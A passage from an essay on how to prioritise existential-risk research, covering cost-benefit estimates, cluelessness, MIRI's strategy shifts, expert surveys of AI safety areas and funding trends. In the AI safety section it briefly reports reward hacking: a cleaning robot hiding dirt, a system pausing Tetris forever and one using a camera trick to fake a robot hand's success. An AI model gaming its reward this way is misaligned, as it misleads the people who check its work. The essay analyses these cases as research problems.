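They assume that the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in every nine, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. With 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation values a life saved at between about $7 million and $16.5 million. Using the lowest figure, and discounting by 7% a year because the benefit may come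 ten years after the cost, the package is worth

0.00055 × 330 million × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

It therefore passes a standard cost-benefit test. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, so it passes even if only their benefit is counted.

The least certain number is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley don't derive. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. If it prevented one in only one in two thousand, the benefit would be about $323 billion and the package would fail the cost-benefit test. Their best guess is one in two hundred, in which case its benefits would far exceed its cost.

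Most of the package can be justified without this guess. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than the biological measures would cost. Pandemics that bad have occurred roughly once a century, so achieving this reduction would require preventing only a fifth of them.

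A total utilitarian and a follower of Narveson could both vote for those measures. A researcher who knows how to improve disease surveillance doesn't have to wait for them to settle their dispute.

### Where the agreement ends

The two would disagree once the government had funded everything that passes the test. Someone who believes that the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad would keep spending, even if that required extreme sacrifices from people alive today. Shulman and Thornley think no democratic government could maintain such a policy. They also expect the extra money to achieve little, because the best measures would already have funding and later ones would overlap with them.

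In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than a thousand people this decade. If it does, there is a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of the outbreak, and better monitoring would halve the chance that an outbreak leads to catastrophe. Whichever measure comes first removes half a percentage point of risk, and the other then removes only a quarter of a point.

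They would also disagree about refuges where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges would save hardly anyone alive today but might save humanity's future. Shulman and Thornley would base spending on what citizens are willing to pay for them. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Moral argument could change this budget. In one survey, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, but 50% did so when prompted to consider the long-term consequences.

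Which risk to choose also depends on one's moral view. On Ord's figures, a full-scale nuclear war is fifty times as likely as a nuclear war that causes an existential catastrophe. With a fixed budget, someone who cared mainly about the far future would therefore probably move money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics. Shulman and Thornley think this would make little difference, because their policy would already have paid for the best work on AI and pandemics. But no government has adopted their policy, so a researcher choosing between nuclear war and pandemics today can't assume that the best work is already funded.

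The agreement does not extend to private donors. On the 0.1-point assumption, the package would save at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at up to $80,000 each. If each person saved lived another 40 years, a year of life would cost up to $2,000. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, estimates that malaria nets provide a year of healthy life for about $52. A donor who cares only about people alive today should probably fund nets, unless she can find a part of the package that is far more cost-effective than the average.

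Rethink Priorities also compared existential risk work with other causes, counting only human lives over the next 120 to 180 years in its favour. Ignoring the far future didn't remove the moral disagreements. One hypothetical project saved an average of 422 healthy years per $1,000, about 22 times as many as nets. But if it had any effect, there was a 45% chance it would increase the risk. A donor with even a slight aversion to wasting her money or doing harm should rate it worse than doing nothing.

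A safer version of the project saved 844 healthy years per $1,000. Campaigns to get hens out of cages achieved the equivalent of 1,132 on Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much hens can feel, and 73 on much lower estimates. Rethink Priorities treats anything within a factor of ten as roughly equal, so the project and the campaigns are about equally good on the first set of estimates, but the project is clearly better on the second.

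### What people learn from working on one danger

A reader of Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project gave two further reasons to do direct research early. Interesting research attracts people who want to do research, rather than those drawn to talking about it. It also teaches things that theorising would not. Software developers often try something, see how it works and then decide what to do next, and the reader recommended doing the same with existential risk.

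Shulman and Thornley, for example, priced a particular package of risk-reduction measures and found that whether a government should buy it depends heavily on how much it reduces the risk and very little on the ethics of future generations. Someone who began with the ethics might have worked on it for years before noticing this.

The best objection to starting with concrete threats is that direct work can commit a whole field to the wrong threat. A researcher who attracts students to the wrong threat wastes their time as well as her own. People who have trained to deal with one threat may also be slow to admit that another is worse.

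Suppose a project on one threat would attract ten people who could work on nothing else, while a broader project would attract six who could move to any threat. If there is a 70% chance that the first project has picked the right threat, it puts an average of seven people to work on the right threat and is the better choice. If the chance is 50%, the average falls to five, and the broader project is better.

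The reader thought early work would not be wasted if people published it and didn't spend too long on a narrow topic. This favours studying several dangers briefly before recruiting many people to work on any of them. The reader also valued long periods of abstract thought, as long as people also worked on concrete threats and tested each kind of work against the other.

### Questions that most people can't answer

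Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that a shortage of good research was holding back efforts to make transformative AI go well. He thought even well-argued best guesses on certain large questions would help people spend far more money productively. The table lists some of these questions.

| Question | How an answer could help |
|---|---|
| How hard will it be to align advanced AI? | If very hard, persuade countries and companies to coordinate. If not, help the wisest developers move faster |
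| Which experiments would show how hard it is? | Run them, or ask forecasters to predict the results |
| How bad would a world run by misaligned AI be, compared with a utopia, a dystopia or something in between? | Decide how much to give up to avoid it |
| What should a company do if it is close to building transformative AI and unsure whether it is safe? | Work out what companies and governments should do now to prepare |
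| Will AI take the world by surprise, or will people see the problems coming? | Move money and people to the plans that suit the likelier case |
| How should funders with long-term goals invest? | One extra percentage point of return a year could be worth over $1 billion in ten years |

Karnofsky thought most of these questions were extremely hard to investigate productively because they are vague and open-ended. That is a good reason for most people to choose a threat question instead, and he thought the vast majority of people weren't suited to this work. But he wanted the few who could make progress to consider it seriously. He estimated that organisations employed fewer than 20 people to work on such questions full-time.

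He advised people to try the work to find out whether it suited them, and not to rule themselves out for lack of experience. They should first imagine a whole day of work on the question, and stop if they have no idea what they would do. Otherwise, they should read enough background to begin, then take a free day and see whether they manage two hours of focused work. Next, they should see whether they can make at least 60 hours of real progress in four weeks. Anyone who gets that far should spend several months drafting an argument for one useful point, then ask for feedback. He expected most people to stop before the four weeks.

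A researcher loses little by trying framework questions, compared with what she can learn. Suppose she has ten years to work and does 1 unit of good a year on threats. She has a 10% chance of being suited to framework questions, in which case she would do 5 units a year on them, and a 90% chance of achieving nothing on them. She would do 10 units of good by working only on threats, and could expect 5 by working only on frameworks. If she first spends two months finding out which suits her, she can expect about 13.8. This assumes that the trial gives the right answer, which is doubtful for questions on which even experts can't easily recognise progress.

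Karnofsky was less enthusiastic about looking for entirely new crucial considerations. As far as he could tell, nobody had found a revolutionary one in over a decade, even though the people who found the first ones were still around. He compared humanity to someone in mortal danger, who should get to safety before reconsidering her goals in life. But she has to know what is threatening her and how to escape it, and several of the questions in his table are about what threats AI poses and how to avoid them.

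### Uncertainty that research may not remove

Bostrom's deliberation ladders have no obvious last step, so a researcher who wants to settle the framework first may never start studying a specific threat. Some of her uncertainty might remain however long she works. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguishes a harmless form of this uncertainty from a more troubling one.

If you help an old woman across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds, which can change which children they conceive and therefore everything those children do. These effects are probably far larger than the help itself, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. But you have no more reason to think that helping her will lead to a future dictator than that refusing will. The two possibilities balance in your expectations, so you can ignore them when you decide.

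In the troubling cases, you have specific reasons to expect important long-run effects, both good and bad, and no agreed way to weigh them. A malaria net may save a child, which changes the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are of quite different kinds, so you can't assume that they balance.

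Greaves suggests that in such cases a reasonable person might hold a set of probability estimates rather than a single one. Suppose the direct benefit of some nets is 1 unit, and the defensible estimates of their long-run effect range from −7 to +5. The total then ranges from −6 to +6. A study that raised every estimate by 2 would be a real advance, but the total would still range from −4 to +8, and the donor wouldn't know whether to buy the nets.

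In a later talk, Greaves (2020) described how this had worked in practice. In 2012, the charity evaluator GiveWell mainly counted the deaths that bed nets prevented among children under five. By 2020 it also included non-fatal illness, stillbirths, and mosquitoes' growing resistance to insecticide. Greaves praised the improvement but thought it had only slightly moved the boundary between what we know and what we are clueless about. The analysis still left out effects on population over many generations, which no trial can run long enough to measure.

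Greaves doesn't claim that research is useless. She discusses making bold estimates of everything that matters until the end of time, though she finds this very uncomfortable. She also doubts how deep the problem goes, because choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children involves the same kind of conflicting reasons, and most people simply use their judgement. But *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a 2019 reply to Greaves, argues that her distinction between the two kinds of case fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

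Cluelessness is an awkward argument for starting with threats, because it applies to them too. Preventing a plague would change the future population far more than supplying bed nets would. If nobody can tell whether such changes are good, nobody can tell whether preventing the plague is good in the long run. A researcher can avoid this difficulty by judging her work only by its nearer effects, as in a cost-benefit analysis, but deciding that only those effects count means answering a framework question.

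### When to stop

In principle, a researcher should stop working on frameworks when another month on them would be worth less than a month on a concrete threat. But working out when that happens is itself a framework question, so she needs a simpler rule.

She could give frameworks a fixed share of her time, such as a fifth. This protects her work on threats however interesting the theory becomes. But she would have to keep working on theory when there was nothing left to find, and leave it when she was close to an answer. A fixed share works badly if most of the value comes at the end, as in the example with three undiscovered considerations, where the last discovery was worth six times as much as the first.

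She could instead stop when recent theoretical work has changed no decision. How long she should wait before stopping depends on how easy such discoveries are to make. Suppose there is an even chance that a decision-changing idea remains to be found, and a year of work has a one in five chance of finding it if it exists. Her first year then has a 10% chance of success. After five years without success, the chance that the idea exists has fallen to about 25%, so the next year has about a 5% chance of success. If the idea would be worth twenty years of threat work, that 5% chance is worth about one year of threat work, so she should stop at roughly this point.

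If the idea would be much harder to find, a lack of results is much weaker evidence that it doesn't exist. If she had a one in fifty chance each year of finding the idea, assuming it exists, five years of failure would lower the probability that it exists only from 50% to about 47%. But at those odds she shouldn't have started, since even her first year had only a 1% chance of success. Similarly, a decade without results is weak evidence about what remains to be found if hardly anyone was looking.

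This rule also requires an honest record. A funder can write down what she plans to support before she reads new theoretical work, then check whether her plans change. Without that record, a funder who enjoys theory can too easily say that it influenced her. The rule can also stop good research for the wrong reason, if funders ignore a sound result.

A more flexible rule is to stop working on a question when all the plausible answers lead to the same next action, and start again when a decision depends on which answer is right. Our researcher could then work on disease surveillance now and return to population ethics if somebody proposes spending billions on refuges. But she may get only a year's notice of a decision that needs ten years of philosophy, so she would need to look ahead for such decisions and perhaps do some of the slow work before she was sure she needed it.

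### Two approaches to AI safety

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has experienced both the benefits and the costs of asking the largest questions first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to develop smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. When Yudkowsky first looked into how to make such a system friendly, he concluded that this assumption was completely wrong. This answer to a framework question overturned MIRI's original plan, and by about 2003 the institute was working on how to make AI safe.

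From 2013, MIRI concentrated on "agent foundations", the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. MIRI thought people would need to understand such reasoning before they could safely build machines much smarter than themselves.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five practical problems, which can be illustrated with a cleaning robot. The robot might break things on its way to the dirt, or exploit a loophole in its instructions by hiding the dirt to earn its reward. People may be unable to check its work often enough. It might put a wet mop into an electrical socket while experimenting with new ways to clean, or fail in a building unlike the ones where it trained.

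Either approach could waste years. Amodei and colleagues emphasised problems relevant to cutting-edge AI systems, whereas a theory of ideal reasoners may not apply to the systems that companies build. MIRI feared that researchers would make progress on the wrong problems, and wrote in its 2024 strategy update that the field was mostly working on topics unrelated to the core difficulties, or in ways that assumed those difficulties away. This criticism covered the whole field and didn't single out *Concrete Problems*.

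The list of practical problems has lasted well. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called the paper a landmark and described work that followed from it. One group built simple simulated worlds to test whether an AI agent avoids changes it can't undo. Others had some success with a method that treats the agent's stated goal as incomplete. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the list to explain AI safety, alongside a later survey that added monitoring and effects on wider systems. In 2025, Shulman and Thornley cited the paper when recommending that the US government fund AI safety research.

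This shows that the paper was influential, but not that researchers have solved the problems it describes. Shulman and Thornley also list systems that earned rewards in ways their designers didn't intend. One paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing, and another used a camera trick to make people think a robot hand was completing its task.

MIRI changed course twice. In 2017 it moved its main effort from agent foundations to a new programme that involved much more engineering, and in December 2020 it announced that the programme had "largely failed". It began to scale back its alignment research, then turned towards policy and public communication in 2023. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called these the organisation's new top priority. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) concluded that alignment research, its own and other people's, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster.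 It now wanted governments to agree to suspend frontier AI research. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book it had announced as part of this effort, came out in September 2025.

The programme that MIRI said had largely failed was the more practical of the two, so this was not simply a defeat for abstract research. But MIRI didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to continue as before either. In 2021 and 2022 it kept that team at the same size without trying to expand it. MIRI had in effect answered the first question in Karnofsky's table by deciding that alignment was very hard, and it then did what he suggested in that case.

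One MIRI staff member disagreed in a note to the strategy update, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best over the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work to support safety standards, and thought research, ideally backed by empirical evidence, would do more to persuade regulators and AI companies than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

A commenter on the update defended foundational work more directly. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought carried light, because they had the wrong concepts. Progress came quickly once Einstein changed those concepts. On this view, MIRI's years of slow progress were only weak evidence that the problem was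 too hard, and more people should develop their own ideas.

MIRI's best reply is that there may not be time. In an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers' median estimate was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years. A breakthrough could come by then, but nobody can schedule one. MIRI's new plan is also a gamble. MIRI called its policy efforts very unlikely to succeed and chose them because every other plan it knew of looked worse.

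## How agendas have been set in practice

MIRI chose its own questions, while other groups have asked outside experts to propose, vote on or score questions so that a government or funder can see what researchers across a field think is worth studying. These groups have rarely asked the experts what they would give up to get an answer.

### From 450 questions to 80

In 2018 the British government published a strategy for biological security, which covers disease outbreaks, invasive species and the misuse of biology. The strategy stressed the importance of research but didn't specify which research to do. In *80 questions for UK biological security*, Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues (2021) describe an exercise at Cambridge meant to identify the research needed.

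A panel of six invited 59 experts in April 2019, and 41 agreed to take part. Most worked at universities or government agencies. The panel asked each of them to consult colleagues and submit between 5 and 25 questions. Each question had to be one that a realistic study could answer, with a factual answer that didn't depend on value judgements. The participants consulted another 168 people. After the organisers merged overlapping questions, 450 remained.

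In June, 32 participants voted for the best 10% of the questions in each category they knew well enough to judge. In July, 35 of the 41 participants met for a day. Small groups discussed the questions, rewrote them and sorted those that remained into 80 gold, 47 silver and 46 bronze. In the last session, the whole group demoted 11 of the gold questions and promoted 11 others to gold.

| Category | Questions | Example |
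|---|---|---|
| Disease threats | 18 | How could the UK run a quarantine so that people comply? |
| Governance and policy | 17 | Which infrastructure is most vulnerable? |
| Invasive species | 15 | How risky is it to import soil? |
| Securing against misuse | 13 | How could terrorists or other private groups most plausibly create a biological threat? |
| Communication and behaviour | 11 | How do the public's views of the risks compare with experts'? |
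| Bioengineering | 6 | Does custom-made DNA threaten the UK? |

Because voters picked the same share of questions from each category, the vote could not show that one category deserved more research than another. The small groups also worked on separate topics for most of the day. The whole group could weigh a question about terrorism against one about soil only in the last session, when most of the list had already taken shape. One of the final 80 questions was how best to divide resources between keeping invasive species out, eradicating them early and limiting the damage, but nobody asked how best to divide resources among the questions on the list.

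The rule requiring factual answers excluded most ethical questions before anyone had considered how useful they might be. A few value judgements remained. One of the final questions asks what principles the UK should adopt for newly created species, such as those made with de-extinction technology. Biologists can describe what such a species might do, but their research can't establish which principles are right.

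Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in the group specialised in laboratory safety or antibiotic resistance. They also had no step for finding questions that hardly anyone studies but that might matter a great deal. This weakness is more serious for existential risk than for crop disease. If only one specialist can see why a question matters, it will get only one vote. Kemp and colleagues suggest that a future workshop appoint devil's advocates to challenge the prevailing view.

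The list also doesn't show when each answer would be needed. The workshop took place in July 2019, and eight months later the UK was in lockdown. By then the government needed an answer to the quarantine question, which had the same standing on the list as the question about soil. The participants couldn't have known that a pandemic was coming, but they could have recorded how much warning a government would have before it needed each answer, which for quarantine is very little.

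### Scores for 105 kinds of AI research

In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues divided technical research on AI safety and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to give numerical ratings to the areas they knew. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 did so. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the results.

Raters scored how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million of extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

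| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as AI models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing whether AI helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, awareness of being tested and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
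| Controlling who can get access to a system | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

The four highest-ranked research areas were all practical work on spotting dangers. Areas of machine learning theory, such as why a model's errors can fall, rise and then fall again as it grows, ranked near the bottom.

This result does not show that respondents opposed work on framework questions, because the survey left out ethics, governance and overall strategy. Its questions were also about progress within two years, which puts slow theoretical work at a disadvantage. A two-year horizon is reasonable if advanced AI is due in 2028, but much less so if it is due in 2050.

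The exact order deserves little weight. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, its promise score would have fallen to 19.8 and it would have come third. On average, each area received about five ratings, and 29 areas had too few to analyse. O'Brien and colleagues say readers should treat the results as directional. They meant their list of the most promising areas to include only those that averaged at least 4 on both scales, but two of the 15 listed areas fall short on tractability.

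### What separate scores leave out

Even with a thousand raters, a funder could not work out her opportunity cost from the scores. When 80,000 Hours multiplies importance, tractability and neglectedness, the units cancel and leave the good done per extra worker. The promise score, by contrast, multiplies two levels of agreement, which have no units, so a funder can't subtract 20.22 from 21.25 to find how much she would lose by backing the lower-scoring area. Research that might prevent 200 deaths and research that might prevent extinction could both get a 5 for importance, since both pass the threshold of 100 deaths.

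Scoring areas separately also hides overlaps. Nine of the 15 most promising areas are about evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm, so work on one may partly substitute for work on another. Suppose project A is worth 10 units, B is worth 9 and C is worth 7. A funder who can afford two would choose A and B from a ranked list. But if A and B would produce much the same findings, they might be worth only 12 together, while A and C are worth 17.

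The ranking also depends on how much money a funder has. Several areas of computer security scored high on importance and low on tractability, and O'Brien and colleagues think these areas may need larger programmes lasting several years. Suppose spending $10 million on protecting AI systems from theft would achieve 1 unit of benefit, because most of the necessary defences would still be missing, but spending $50 million would achieve 30. If every other project costs $10 million and achieves 4 units, security ranks last for a funder with $10 million but first for a funder with $50 million, because five other projects would achieve only 20 units in total.

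Another drawback, raised by a respondent, is that research predicting what larger models will be able to do might help people build them. Work in the top-ranked area could therefore speed up the danger as well as give warning of it. Raters could allow for this in their importance score if they thought of it, but they were not asked to in either statement.

The organizers of the 2022 forecasting tournament came closer to measuring opportunity cost by asking participants to divide 100 new researchers among the risks. To add a researcher to AI, a participant had to take one away from another risk, such as nuclear war, whereas survey respondents can give every area a 5. O'Brien and colleagues found that 52 of their 53 survey respondents rated at least one area highly on both scales.

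### Lists without a ranking

Michael Aird's *Crucial questions for longtermists* (2020) assumes that the long-term future matters a great deal and collects the strategic questions on which people who share that assumption disagree. It mostly leaves moral questions aside and doesn't score the questions it collects. Aird wrote it for Convergence Analysis, the organisation that argued for putting strategy before tactics.

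A question makes the list only if it helps explain why people make different choices or if some of them have overlooked it. Questions on which they all agree are left out. This is a rough test of the value of information, because it selects questions whose answers could change what somebody does, but it doesn't measure how much better the new choice would be. The list gives equal standing to how likely we are to share the universe with aliens, how hard it will be to make AI safe, and whether investments would keep growing for centuries.

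Aird breaks the big questions down into smaller ones, which helps a researcher see how her answer would be used. For example, one question under whether humanity would recover from a collapse is how small a population could be and still have enough genetic diversity to survive. A reader with a background in population biology thought this was probably less important than other factors in whether a small population recovers. If rebuilding an industrial economy would take 50,000 people, it hardly matters whether genetic diversity requires 500 or 5,000.

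Aird still ranked the questions roughly by moving those that seemed less important, including those about most natural risks, to a separate document. But there is a good reason not to go much further. A moral philosopher and a virologist have different opportunity costs, so no single order could suit them both. One of Aird's suggestions for later work would help them more, a model in which readers enter their own estimates and see what those estimates imply.

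In November 2025, in *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?*, Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to imagine receiving $20 million at the start of 2026. The readers had to give it all away but could choose when, and were asked what they would most want to know first. Naming a sum makes people think about alternatives, and several respondents did so directly.

One reader asked for marginal values, meaning how much good an additional $10 million, $50 million, $100 million or $500 million would do in each field. Another wanted figures on money and staff, because he often relied on neglectedness and had no solid numbers for it. A third wanted research on the welfare of soil animals and microorganisms. Someone who also cared about suffering in the smallest creatures replied that he would rather see the effort go into preventing torture, and pointed to 120 forum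 posts on invertebrates against 7 on cluster headaches. The third reader answered that funding would be a better guide than posts and asked how much the world spends on preventing torture, which the other man didn't know.

Peter Wildeford replied that he had no questions, since he already knew how he would spend the money. We can't tell from his reply whether he is right that nothing he could learn would change his mind. If he is, research has no value for his decision, but if he is overconfident, he would benefit from it.

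Clatterbuck and colleagues asked for questions but didn't ask anyone to score them. The resulting thread therefore shows what a few interested people were unsure about, but not which of those uncertainties were most important to resolve.

*Solving the Right Problem*, a project by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, is a systematic review of "threat models", which are step-by-step accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The reviewers accept papers, book chapters and blog posts that develop such accounts or a way of classifying them. They exclude work that proposes a remedy but only assumes the danger. In spring 2026 they were still asking experts to send documents the review had missed.

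The Existential Risk Observatory's *Open internship position + call for collaborations on threat model-dependent alignment* gives the reason for the project. Its writer has the impression that researchers often talk past each other because they have different dangers in mind and don't say so. Some expect an AI system to improve itself and seize control. Others expect people to lose their influence gradually as AI takes over more of the economy and government. After the review, the organisation wants to find out where researchers disagree and ask which kinds of alignment research and which laws would help against each danger.

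This is a framework question confined to one risk, and its value depends on how many projects the answer would redirect. Suppose 100 researchers work on safeguards that help only if AI seizes control suddenly, and there is a 40% chance that the real danger is gradual. An answer could then prevent much wasted work. If their safeguards would help in both cases, the answer would redirect nobody. The review will catalogue the threat models without showing which is most likely, so most of this value will have to come from the later stages.

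### Where the money and the papers went

A few large funders set many of these priorities when they choose their grants. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on global catastrophic risks, gave away $34.33 million that year. About $29 million went to AI and about $2.5 million to biosecurity. The remaining $3 million or so went to all other causes, including forecasting and fertility.

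Nuclear security has far fewer donors. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, an essay written after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, put all philanthropy for it at perhaps $30 million. Open Philanthropy budgeted $40 million for a single call for proposals on AI safety, which closed in April 2025. Longview, however, helped start a $10 million consortium to revive giving on nuclear risks, according to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

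These figures allow a rough check on the invented staffing numbers for AI and nuclear war. With equal tractability, nuclear war ranked first on the superforecasters' and the experts' forecasts if AI had at least about five times as many workers. If money stands in for workers, that threshold is roughly $150 million, and AI safety probably gets more. Besides the grants already mentioned, *AI safety funder bulletin* lists one funder, Macroscopic Ventures, that planned to donate $100 million in a year. These limited real figures therefore support the invented ones. On Ord's estimates, which make AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, AI would stay ahead until it received about $3 billion.

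Counting only philanthropic spending leaves out work that governments and companies fund. Governments employ people to guard nuclear material and negotiate arms treaties, and AI companies pay their own safety researchers. If governments spend a great deal on preventing nuclear war, a donor's next dollar there does less good than one would estimate from the $30 million in philanthropy alone.

Climate philanthropy illustrates the same point on a larger scale. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) argues that AI safety is underfunded by comparing it with climate change, which it says received $9 billion to $15 billion in philanthropy in 2023, at least 300 times the nuclear figure. But most of that money aims to prevent floods, droughts and lost harvests, which may be well worth doing even if climate change poses little risk of extinction. The comparison shows that AI safety is more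 neglected, but deciding whether it should get the next dollar also requires knowing what that dollar would achieve in each field.

Such figures also go out of date quickly. Longview directed more than $50 million in 2025 by its own account, and more than $60 million according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which puts this at over twice Longview's 2024 figure. The bulletin also reports that a total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by the following June. Not all of this money was for AI, but a researcher who chose a field because it was short of money in 2024 should check whether it still is.

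Jehn and colleagues found that most existential risk research published between 2000 and 2010 was about governance or the foundations of the field, and that later research spread across more specific topics. For instance, papers on food security after a catastrophe formed a distinct group only from 2015. AI now has the most papers, with climate change a close second.

The field very roughly began with frameworks and then moved on to threats. We can't tell whether that was the best order, because there is no second field that began with threats to compare it with. The order may not have been deliberate, since a philosopher can define existential risk alone, whereas a study of how to feed the world without sunlight needs agronomists and climate models. The food security papers draw directly on the foundational ones, which suggests that the early work helped. But a small group of authors wrote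 many of the field's articles, so the order may partly reflect what a few people found interesting.

### Closures and a change of direction

Researchers also move when their institution closes. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed growing administrative difficulties with the university's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. It said the faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

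For more than three years, a hiring freeze prevented the institute from replacing people who left or hiring specialists for new questions, however important those questions were. Its output shrank because of the freeze, and nothing in that account suggests that its questions had stopped mattering. An analyst who took the shrinking output as a sign of diminishing returns to research on the subject would have been wrong.

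The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, closed in 2025. Anyone can still take up the questions in its research agendas, and there may now be more reason to do so. If 20 people work on a question and half leave, then under the logarithmic rule one more researcher is worth twice as much as before. But she has lost the colleagues who would have corrected her drafts, and perhaps the only department that would have hired her. Questions are often neglected because it is hard to make a living working on them.

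In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it had chosen to shift its focus to helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem for years, but it now thought AGI might well arrive by 2030, and that most of the best things its readers could do involved preparing for this. It kept its older material on other problems online.

This applies the argument from early deadlines to a whole organisation. People who will be useful by 2030 need advice now, while advice about slower problems can wait. The organisation's advice influences where newcomers go, so the opportunity cost falls on those slower problems. A student who might have become an excellent biosecurity researcher may never hear the case for entering the field. The size of the opportunity cost depends on who else is making that case, and on whether AGI arrives nearer to 2030 or 2050.

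### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics make a broader complaint about opportunity cost. They say talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on the public in three experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had another 4,800 in the United States.

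In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, participants in three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential threats from AI, another only about its immediate harms, and a third only about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. In the last experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

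Headlines about existential risk from AI made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But the headlines didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms also rose, by 0.18 points. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

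One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third, larger experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance. If the headlines distract people at all, the effect is too small or too inconsistent for these experiments to establish.

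The experiments measure how worried people say they are after reading a few headlines, not what researchers work on or what funders pay for. The difference matters because a participant can give a high rating to both extinction and biased hiring software, just as an expert can give a 5 to every area of research, but a researcher can't spend the same year on both problems. Months of news coverage might also affect people differently from five headlines.

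The closest evidence on researchers' time is the field's shift towards papers on pandemics in 2020. Jehn and colleagues point to a similar finding in the life sciences, where publications on COVID-19 rose sharply that year while those on all other topics declined. A sudden rise in attention to one danger can therefore probably draw researchers away from others. Neither example shows what happens when the danger is AI. Both also come from an emergency that closed laboratories, so the same might not happen when a risk gains attention slowly.

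When funders that specialize in catastrophic risks spend part of a fixed budget on AI, most are likely to give up work on another catastrophe rather than work on present harms. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, exists to reduce catastrophic risks and help humanity flourish. If it had given $5 million less to AI, the money would more probably have gone to biosecurity or forecasting than to studies of biased hiring software. A charitable foundation that funds both kinds of AI research, or a parliament with time for one AI bill, does have to choose between existential risk and present harms, as the critics describe.
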